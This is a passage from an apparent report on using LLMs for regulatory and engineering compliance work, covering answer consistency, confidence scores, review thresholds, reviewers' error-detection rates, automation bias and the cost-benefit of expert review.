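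The gold standard was a completed template for an example battery. For the assessment, it was a checklist that combined two published templates. One score measured how much of the required content was present, and another measured whether the same fields appeared in every run.

| | Battery passport | Data protection assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the regulation's text in the prompt | 1.00 for all five models | 0.49 to 0.92 |
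| Consistency with the most detailed prompt | 1.00 for the four models with a result | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Required content often missing | Almost none | Compliance mechanisms, remaining risk, storage limits |

The passports were nearly complete whatever the prompt, but few were usable. Of the 400, 63.2 percent matched the required data format, and only 13, or 3.2 percent, passed a full validator that also checks how the elements fit together. More guidance reduced the share that matched the format, from 98 percent with the regulation's text in the prompt to 5 percent with the full template. Software can find all these faults, so an organisation should run the validator first and have the expert review only the content. The completeness score is little help in judging whether the content is correct, because a passport can include a cobalt concentration but give the wrong number.

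For the assessments, consistency was a poor guide to quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Mistral model included the most required content, but they scored only 0.51 and 0.49 on consistency when given just the regulation's text. The small Qwen model scored at least 0.90 at every level but left out more. Choosing which drafts to release by their consistency would therefore have favoured less complete ones. Most of these models are old or small, and current ones may omit less.

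### "What" questions and "why" questions

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, sorted questions more finely. Their documents describe simulations of how people such as shop staff behave. Modellers who follow a reporting standard for such simulations state what data they used and why. Siebers and Frantz gave DeepSeek-V3 one published paper and 44 questions eight times, then measured how similar the eight answers to each question were, on a scale where 1 means the same content.

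Administrative questions scored 0.921, and descriptive questions, such as which data sources the authors used, scored 0.750. Questions that asked for reasons scored 0.551. The block of questions on whether data existed and how the researchers collected it, many of which ask for reasons, scored 0.550. Based on this pattern, Siebers and Frantz propose minimal review for descriptive answers and thorough review for explanations and evaluations, ideally with several runs side by side.

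The gap between 0.921 and 0.550 is less impressive than it looks because the 0.921 comes from a single question, which asks for the paper's own publication details. Some of the gap is probably also a difference in wording, since the measure compares texts and the same justification can be written in many more ways than a reference can. Siebers and Frantz warn that the measure captures shared topics, not correctness.

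Consistent answers can also be wrong. If a model picks the wrong row of the valve table on every run, its rating will be close to 1 and the answer will get minimal review.

When a model answers a compliance question differently across runs, that is a good reason to call in an expert, though consistent answers are a poor reason to skip expert review. The two least consistent questions asked the researchers to justify leaving something out. Siebers and Frantz suggest that answers to such questions vary because the paper itself is vague on the point or doesn't address it. Similarly, if a model is asked why a clause does not apply and gives different reasons across several runs, the project file may not contain a reason.

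A human-written gold standard can also be wrong. In the study, the human-written answers gave the simulation's purpose as "prediction", while the models answered that it was explanation and description, and quoted the simulation paper. Siebers and Frantz, one of whom co-wrote that paper, judged the models right.

### Whether a clause applies

Engineers at Volvo Penta, which makes engines and power systems for boats and industrial machines, go through each standard clause by clause to decide which clauses apply to a given product. For their master's thesis with the company, *An NLP-based System for Automated Compliance Analysis and Requirement Classification*, Ding and Lindén (2025) built a system to do the first pass. For each clause, the system finds the most similar parts of the project description and passes them to an LLM along with the clause. The LLM then decides whether the clause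 is a requirement and, if so, whether it applies.

Ding and Lindén tested the system on 256 clauses of EN 1175, a standard for the electrical safety of industrial trucks. Senior compliance engineers had already assessed these clauses for one project. Over five runs, the best version, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 77.5 percent accurate and found 94.3 percent of the applicable clauses. The first run went as follows:

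| | Engineers: applies | Engineers: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| System: applies | 131 | 48 |
| System: does not apply | 7 | 70 |

(The thesis gives the last figure as 77, but the total of 256 and the stated accuracy require 70.)

The system found most of the applicable clauses partly because it tended to answer "applies", as it did for 70 percent of the clauses. A program that always answered "applies" would have found every applicable clause and been 54 percent accurate. This tendency is deliberate and sensible, since missing a requirement can make the product illegal to sell, whereas including an unnecessary one adds some work.

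It also suggests a simple review threshold, in which an expert checks every "does not apply" answer and the system releases the others. In the first run, the expert would have read 77 clauses, or 30 percent, and could have recovered all seven missed requirements. The system would have released the 48 false alarms, but an engineer who starts designing to a clause has a fair chance of noticing that it doesn't belong to the product. For this task, the model's answer is a better basis for routing than the question type, which is the same for all 256 clauses.

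Nearly all the errors occurred because the project description was not detailed enough for the model to identify clauses that were the responsibility of the finished machine's manufacturer or that fell outside Volvo Penta's products. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could not supply the missing facts.

Ding and Lindén also interviewed six compliance engineers, system engineers and project managers. All six would use the tool with human oversight and named a missed requirement as the most serious risk. A regulatory affairs manager said, "Everything is my risk." Five expected to save time, one of them 30 percent or more. But they noted that the saving would disappear if they had to verify every clause, which one called "double work". Checking only the "does not apply" answers would avoid most of that work. Whether this would satisfy the regulatory affairs manager depends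 on how many of the seven missed requirements the reviewer would notice.

### Whether the product meets the clause

Some clauses only require comparing two numbers, which doesn't take an LLM. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*, propose a system in which AI reads the dimensions and tolerances from a drawing, and fixed rules outside the LLM do the arithmetic. Critical or uncertain findings go to an authorised engineer. They have tested the rules only on values that people copied from drawings by hand, so they have no evidence on how the whole system performs. Dividing the work this way still makes sense, because a fixed rule will compare 215 with 200 correctly, and the expert can concentrate on whether the rating is right.

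Missing evidence is harder to find than an error on the page, because only someone who knows what the standard expects will notice the gap. Robert, Olea and Hindka (2025), in *Accelerating Software Acquisition Using Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance*, use LLMs to compare US defence software documents with safety standards. Their examples include a design document that promises a response within 50 milliseconds where the requirement is 5, and a test report that covers functional and integration tests but has no safety tests. They let the model flag such problems but leave people to resolve them, because they consider automating that step riskier. Their results are preliminary.

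Other clauses require a judgement, such as whether human oversight of a machine is adequate. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLMs on such clauses from the EU's AI Act. An LLM wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, including ones for road traffic and gas supply. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply, and the models did the same.

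Agreement between a model and the middle of three expert scores ranged from 0.624 to 0.863, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts on all but seven excerpts. The experts agreed less well with one another, at 0.651 on a related measure, and gave one excerpt on credit scoring a 1 and two 5s. These results don't show that the best models are better than experts, because the middle score smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than any one expert's score. Two of the six experts were also consistently harsher or more lenient than the others, and without them agreement among the experts rises to 0.786.

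For a review threshold, the direction of the models' errors matters more than the averages. The model o3 mini scored an excerpt as more compliant than the experts did in 54.2 percent of cases, and as less compliant in 1.7 percent. GPT-4o was also lenient, and when Marino and colleagues told it to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but also agreed less with the experts. A lenient model produces wrong "complies" answers, and nobody complains about those. Several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were slightly stricter than the experts, so an organisation has to measure how lenient or strict its own model is.

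Disagreement between experts also limits what any threshold can achieve. If two of three qualified reviewers would pass a document and the third would fail it, the residual error rate depends on who does the review. Sign-off in such cases reflects one person's judgement, so an organisation may want a second opinion more than a better model.

### Questions that need several look-ups

The number of facts a model has to connect to answer a question may predict errors better than whether it is a "what" or a "why" question. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models of summer 2026 a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions. Each question required two to five linked look-ups, such as finding the version of a document that was in force, then a clause in it, then a figure in a monthly report.

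| Linked look-ups | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92 to 100% |
| 3 | 70 to 89% |
| 4 | 67 to 75% |
| 5 | 38 to 71% |

These figures are for a folder that also held irrelevant documents. When Sánchez supplied only the relevant ones, overall accuracy rose by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. The test is small, with only seven questions that required five look-ups, and an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on the automatic grading. But the decline appears in all six models, which are far newer than those in most studies of compliance answers.

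An organisation can count the look-ups a question requires before it runs the model. Finding the valve rating takes one look-up if the prompt gives the temperature and the supplier's package contains the table. It takes at least three if the model must find the design temperature in the buyer's specification, the steel grade in a certificate and the rating in the standard. A rule that released all extractions would treat both cases alike.

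### Confidence scores for written answers

Sorting by type leaves both right and wrong answers in every group. To separate them, an organisation needs a score for each answer, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100.

Researchers often judge a score by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score. Kumar measured 0.692 for stated confidence on invoice fields. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC measured 0.55 to 0.74 on invoices and advertising orders.

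A second option is to average the token probabilities over the answer, if the model's provider makes them available. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which an LLM writes, and it calculates a probability for each. Kumar measured 0.705 for this method. Its weakness is that the probability measures how likely the next piece of text is, not whether the fact is correct. Once a model has selected the 500°F row, "170" is very probable, even if that is the wrong row.

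Counting matching answers across repeated runs requires no access to the model's internals. For drafted compliance answers, the system should compare verdicts, since the wording will nearly always differ. Kumar measured 0.744 for five runs. Jin and colleagues found that agreement between runs was no better than the model's stated confidence and cost five times as much.

Checking whether a model's answers agree across runs can catch errors that vary, but not errors the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested older open models on trivia and science questions and separated out the errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra runs. An agreement score did well on the other errors (0.82 to 0.92), but on the repeated ones it was about as good as chance or worse (0.36 to 0.54). Larger models made fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many of the repeated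 ones. If this still holds, agreement will become less useful as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones.

A different model can help because it tends to make different mistakes. On the questions where one Qwen model kept repeating an error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues combined agreement between two models with checks on whether the print was legible and whether the value appeared where it usually does in similar documents. Their combined score ranged from 0.92 to 0.997.

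Evidence on the calibration of recent models is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that larger models, and those that reason for longer, state their confidence more accurately. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error score of 0.103 (lower is better), while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study and worse than models from the previous generation. Flash-Lite is also one of the two models that Jin and colleagues tested, so their poor results for stated confidence may not apply to the largest models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, the verdicts of newer proprietary models matched their stated confidence better than those of older ones. This shows that the newer models are more consistent, but not that their verdicts are correct.

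Stated confidence also differs between large models. In a separate chart-reading test by Sánchez, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8, and 84.3 percent of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 89.3, and 97.1 percent of its answers were right. A cut-off of 95 would probably have released more of Gemini's answers than of Fable's. An organisation that changes its model therefore has to set its cut-off again.

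### An example of routing by agreement

The Volvo Penta figures are enough to work through a threshold that uses agreement. Ding and Lindén ran the same 256 clauses five times:

| Runs with the most common answer | Clauses |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 238 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 3 of 5 | 6 |

Suppose the company releases the 238 unanimous answers and sends the other 18, or 7 percent of the total, to an expert. The first run contained 55 errors. Even if all 18 answers were wrong and the expert corrected every one, 37 errors would remain among the unanimous answers, so the error rate would be at least 14.5 percent, compared with 21.5 percent without review.

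At least 15 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, and the company can't filter them out by raising the cut-off, because five out of five is already the highest score. Ding and Lindén describe the model's 98 percent consistency as a strength, and it does make the tool predictable, but the expert can't tell from unanimity which answers are wrong.

Adding the rule about "does not apply" answers would work much better. If the expert also reviewed all 77 of those answers, the workload would rise to between 30 and 37 percent, depending on how many were already due for review. If the expert made no mistakes, the only errors left in the answers used would be false alarms.

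### Holding the error rate below a limit

The cost-based threshold for condition reports needs scores that are true probabilities. Conformal methods don't. They use a set of answers that experts have already marked to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit. One version works like this:

1. Experts mark several hundred past answers as right or wrong. The answers must be of the same kind as those the system will produce in use.
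2. The system gives each answer a score, by any of the methods above.
3. The organisation chooses a limit, such as 5 percent errors among released answers, and how sure it wants to be of meeting it, such as 95 percent.
4. Starting from the strictest cut-off, it lowers the cut-off in steps. At each step it counts the errors above the cut-off and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the size of the sample.
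5. It stops before that upper estimate passes the limit. New answers that score above the cut-off skip review.

The fourth step distinguishes this method from ordinary tuning, and *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both. Ordinary tuning uses the lowest cut-off at which the error rate among the marked answers stays within the limit, without allowing for chance. If five of 100 answers above the cut-off are wrong, the observed error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could be 10 percent. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that such cut-offs do not generally guarantee the error rate among accepted answers.

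Strict error limits require many marked answers. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 5 percent, an organisation needs 59 marked answers above the cut-off with no errors among them. A limit of 1 percent requires 299, and a limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000, but few firms have that many expert-checked pressure ratings.

A weak score does not break the guarantee. It means that almost nothing skips review, as Jin and colleagues found with a limit of 10 percent:

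| Score | Share of fields released |
|---|---|
| Agreement across five runs | 0 to 0.4% |
| Stated confidence | 0.1 to 7.0% |
| Combined score with a second model | 49 to 72% |

Agreement failed here, as in the Volvo Penta example, because too many of the unanimous answers were wrong. With a limit of 5 percent, the combined score released 28 to 68 percent of fields. Jin and colleagues do not report a stricter limit, and 5 percent is far too high for a pressure rating. However, their two models were small and extracted only 52 to 64 percent of fields correctly under strict marking. A better model would let more fields through at the same limit.

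The guarantee holds only while new documents resemble the marked ones. A supplier with an unfamiliar data sheet, a new edition of a standard or an update to the model can break it without any visible sign. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets cut-offs on separate data, but explicitly claims no guarantee if the data shift. In Kumar's results, a score trained on invoices still ranked fields from shop receipts fairly well, at 0.858, but its probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average. Recalibrating on receipts reduced the gap to 2.5 points. Financial institutions already have to check samples of processed items, including those approved automatically, and Jin and colleagues suggest using the results to update the score and the cut-off periodically.

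The limit also applies to the average of everything released, so a safe group can hide a dangerous one, as with the condition reports. Here the groups may be types of answer, since Kumar found that scores were well calibrated for numbers but overconfident for free text.

The remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each type of question, as Jin and colleagues do for each type of field. Each type then needs its own set of marked answers, which are easy to collect for table readings and hard to collect for rarer questions. A firm that writes 40 justifications a year for clauses that don't apply would need a year and a half of them without an error to support even a 5 percent limit on the error rate. Until then, an expert has to review every justification.

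## How well experts catch errors in AI-written documents

Expert review removes an error only if the expert notices it. The examples so far have assumed that experts catch 75 percent of errors in one case and 100 percent in others. Detection rates inferred from experiments range from about 25 percent to nearly 90 percent, depending on the kind of error and how much work it takes to check.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. But very few experiments seem to have counted the errors engineers catch in AI-written documents. The closest ones study software and requirements. The clearest counts come from medicine, where a reviewer also has to compare a fluent draft with a record.

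### Evidence from software, requirements and safety analysis

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant worked under three conditions: the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a "silent" defect that the checks missed.

Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others misread that evidence. The wrong valve rating is a silent defect.

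The closest experiment on engineering documents used an LLM to help reviewers, not to write the text. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to find flaws such as ambiguous wording and contradictory numbers in two specifications of about 40 requirements each. Each specification had about 20 known flaws, and each student inspected one with ChatGPT and the other without it.

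The students scored about 8 percent higher without ChatGPT, on a measure that combines the share of flaws found with the share of reported flaws that were real. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the loss is unclear, but there was no sign of a gain. ChatGPT also saved no time. Students who started without it improved by about 12 percent by the second session, compared with about 7 percent for those who started with it. This slower learning matters to any firm that trains future reviewers on AI-assisted work. The students were novices using models from 2024 and 2025 on specifications for simple video games, so an experienced engineer with a current model might do better.

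Flaws in AI-written engineering documents can be hard to see. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found that LLM-written systems engineering documents closely resembled expert-written ones in a text comparison, but a manual comparison found requirements defined too early, unsupported estimates, and too much specification. Reviewers have no source to check an unsupported estimate against, so they have to notice that the source is missing.

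Studies of safety analysis mostly measure the LLM's errors, using experts as judges. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one in which about half of the unsafe control actions (commands that could lead to a hazard) listed by ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction. The study counted only the errors the experts noticed, so it gives an error rate for an old model but doesn't show what share of the errors experts catch.

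### Counts from medicine

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the physicians missed each error, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a range of 13 to 15, which would mean that 25 to 35 percent of the physicians caught each error. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves.

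The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts without any edits. Since they missed 65 to 75 percent of the errors, they must have edited many other drafts without correcting the error. A firm that tracks how often reviewers change an output, as IMDA suggests, could therefore overestimate how many errors they catch.

Physicians with more time did better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

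Physicians who received only sound recommendations chose the right main diagnosis 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for those who received some flawed ones. If the second group did equally well on its three cases with sound recommendations, it was right in about 62 percent of the cases with flawed ones. That is about twice the rate in the message experiment, but these physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, while an engineer with sixty supplier decisions to clear in an afternoon has about four minutes for each.

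*For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note and found omissions particularly hard to spot. A clinician who took part in the conversation being documented already knows what the note should contain, but an engineer reading a supplier's data package usually has no such memory to rely on.

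In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5 percent of an LLM's responses. Many were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. Cardiologists working with the LLM usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Review seems to work well when the reviewer knows the case and the error contradicts information they already have.

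### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the engineer accepts 170 psig. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, if the LLM does not mention that a test certificate is missing from the valve package, the engineer may not think to look for it.

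Incorrect suggestions can greatly reduce experts' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

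Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the tasks, and the studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects or none. The physicians in the message and diagnosis experiments were also experts on realistic tasks, but their mistakes would not have harmed any patients. An engineer whose name goes on a document has more reason to check it than those physicians had to check their work.

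In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Experts are therefore likely to check a pressure rating, but more likely to sign off on a recommendation to reject a supplier without checking it, because that is harder to verify. This is a problem for the common rule of holding recommendations for expert approval, because experts are most tempted to defer on those outputs.

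Attention also falls when errors are rare. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", though the interviews could not show how long such alertness lasts. In the medical experiments, between 22 and 50 percent of the AI's outputs were wrong. A reviewer of an LLM that is wrong 1 percent of the time will see errors far less often, so these experiments probably overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in routine work.

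Seeing the AI's answer first may narrow what a reviewer thinks of. Siddique describes four ways this could happen in safety analysis. The AI's list shapes what engineers consider a hazard. Engineers then spend most of their time (60 to 70 percent, by his estimate) verifying the list, and less time looking for what it omits. They doubt hazards they found themselves if the AI missed them. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the whole job.

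In his model, these effects multiply. If each of the first three left an engineer with 80 percent of the normal ability to find new hazards, the three together would leave 51 percent. The theory fits the experiments on automation bias, but he has not measured its parameters, so it can't supply a detection rate for setting a threshold.

### Tests of remedies

The most direct remedy is to have experts reach their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Siddique's model also supports it. In one of his designs, the engineer writes the hazard analysis and then asks the AI what it missed.

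People who make their own judgement first can still be misled by an AI's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw advice that could contradict it, and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. The cadets' training and experience did not seem to make them any more willing to follow correct advice.

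In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested the same order of work with 12 experts, who scored 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their ratings. The AI's scores included 26 planted errors. There was a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen sound score, compared with 50% for guessing. They could tell good output from bad fairly well, but far from perfectly.

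On the scores without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale after they saw the AI's comments. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read those comments, which makes this gain less certain.

Having an engineer make an independent judgement before seeing the LLM's answer takes about as much work as doing the job without AI. A firm could require this only for the fact that decides the case. For the valve, the engineer would write down the rating from the table before seeing the LLM's figure, and comparing the two would show that the LLM had used the wrong row.

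Source links take less effort, but the evidence for them is indirect. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the right table makes checking easy in this way. The engineer still has to read the row heading, because 170 does appear on the linked page, and seeing it there doesn't confirm that it is the right value.

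LLMs can also cite a page as support for a wrong value. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into data they had extracted by hand and asked an LLM to check it. The LLM approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped columns or rows, and cited page numbers to support them. Software that checks whether a value appears on the cited page would catch an invented citation but not a swapped column, because the swapped values are still on the page.

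Observations suggest that error checklists help experts catch errors, but the effect has not been measured. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) worked with NASA researchers to list 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten other scientists and engineers then used the list to judge an LLM's answers about their own papers. The list appeared to help them notice subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. An engineer checking another company's documents would start with less knowledge and might need the list more.

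Labelling text as AI-generated adds review time without a proven benefit. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but some of it was labelled as LLM-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60 percent longer, but their eye movements showed no more thorough reading. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found.

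General training doesn't seem to be enough either. The 44 physicians in the diagnosis trial had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

A second opinion from other AI models has the best experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A green light on a wrong answer could also make a reviewer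 less careful than no light would.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as a missing piece of information. Litvak did not count false alarms, each of which would take an expert time to check. It might make sense to use several models to search for errors in the text and have the expert look for missing information.

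A firm can also plant errors in its own documents to estimate how many its reviewers miss. EPRI's blind sampling instead estimates the errors in outputs that skip review. If a firm plants 100 errors over a year and reviewers catch 60, their detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The firm must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the documents. The experiments above do not test whether reviewers become more alert when they know that errors are being planted.

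### How much review people can do

The best evidence on review capacity comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

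By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total volume was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
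| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but if reviewers can do only a fixed amount of thorough review, a threshold that sends them twice as many documents will mainly produce more approvals.

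The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Much of the lost human review may not have been catching serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead.

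However, a change gets reverted only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Counting reverts therefore misses defects that nobody has found yet, defects that developers repair with new code, and code that works but is hard to maintain. The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number rises. Here, reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Engineering documents give even less feedback, since they have no automatic tests.

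*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source code from 224 organisations, where human review became rarer as signs of AI automation increased. The share of pull requests that got a human review stayed at about 80 percent for those without signs of AI, and the typical rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor gets equal weight, which suggests that a few very active contributors cause it.

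*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. When they used AI, contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and who probably knew it least, got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The pattern was reversed for work without AI.

### When review pays

Every review costs money, but it saves money only when the output contains an error and the reviewer catches it. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, d the detection rate, L the loss if someone acts on the error, and R the cost of the review.

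Without review, the expected loss is e × L. With review, the firm pays R and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is R + e × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when:

e × d × L > R

If a review costs $100 and a missed error costs $2,400, review by perfect reviewers is worth the cost when the chance of an error is above 100 ÷ 2,400, or 4.2 percent. (EPRI's formula gives 4 percent for the same amounts because it doesn't subtract the screening cost saved when a report is wrongly released.) If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 8.3 percent. If they catch 30 percent, roughly the rate in the patient-message experiment, it rises to 13.9 percent.

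For outputs with an error chance between 4.2 and 8.3 percent, whether review is worthwhile depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Releasing 1,000 outputs with a 6 percent error chance without review would lead to $144,000 in losses. Reviewing them all would cost $100,000. If reviewers caught half the errors, $72,000 in losses would remain, and the firm would be $28,000 worse off than without review. If they caught 90 percent, the total cost of review and remaining losses would be $114,400, a saving of almost $30,000.

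A firm can often stop reviewing some outputs and review the rest more carefully on the same budget. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, and reviewers spend $100 on each output and catch 50 of the errors. Reviewing only the riskiest 500 outputs at $200 each costs the same. If those 500 contain 70 of the errors and the extra time raises detection to 80 percent, the reviewers catch 56. This works only if the firm can identify the riskier half and the extra time improves detection, which it can test with planted errors.

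A detected error also has to be corrected properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food-benefit payments, assuming that AI flags 80 percent of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 percent of those, or 64 percent overall. Lowering either rate to 60 percent had a similar effect when AI review was combined with ordinary review, with 25 jurisdictions meeting their error target at the lower flagging rate and 24 at the lower correction rate.

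Reviewers can do harm as well, by changing right answers to wrong ones. If they do this to a share f of the right answers, and each such mistake also costs L, the condition becomes:

e × d × L > R + (1 − e) × f × L

The table gives the error chance above which a $100 review pays when the loss is $2,400:

| Detection rate | No right answers changed | 1% changed to wrong | 5% changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
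| 100% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 10.1% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 16.7% | 26.2% |

If reviewers catch 50 percent of errors but make 5 percent of correct answers wrong, even free review adds more errors than it removes whenever the LLM is wrong less than 9.1 percent of the time. Experiments with planted errors often don't measure the second rate, f, although a firm can do so by checking how often reviewers introduce errors into outputs known to be correct. Missed errors and introduced errors may also have different consequences, as with the condition reports.

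More accurate models weaken the case for review because they leave fewer errors to catch and may make reviewers less alert. If the chance of an error falls from 10 to 5 percent and the detection rate drops from 80 to 40 percent, the expected benefit of a review falls from $192 to $48. Review still pays when losses are severe. If an error would cost $100,000, a $100 review that catches half of the errors pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 0.2 percent. But the other half still get through, so the residual error rate may be far too high even when the review pays for itself.

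The review cost should include the time spent correcting drafts, which can cancel the time saved by not writing them. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and warns that reviewing the drafts may offset it. A thorough review can easily take longer than that. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, describes mistakes that take up doctors' time. The formula also leaves out the value of assigning responsibility through a sign-off.

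### Whether trust tracks accuracy

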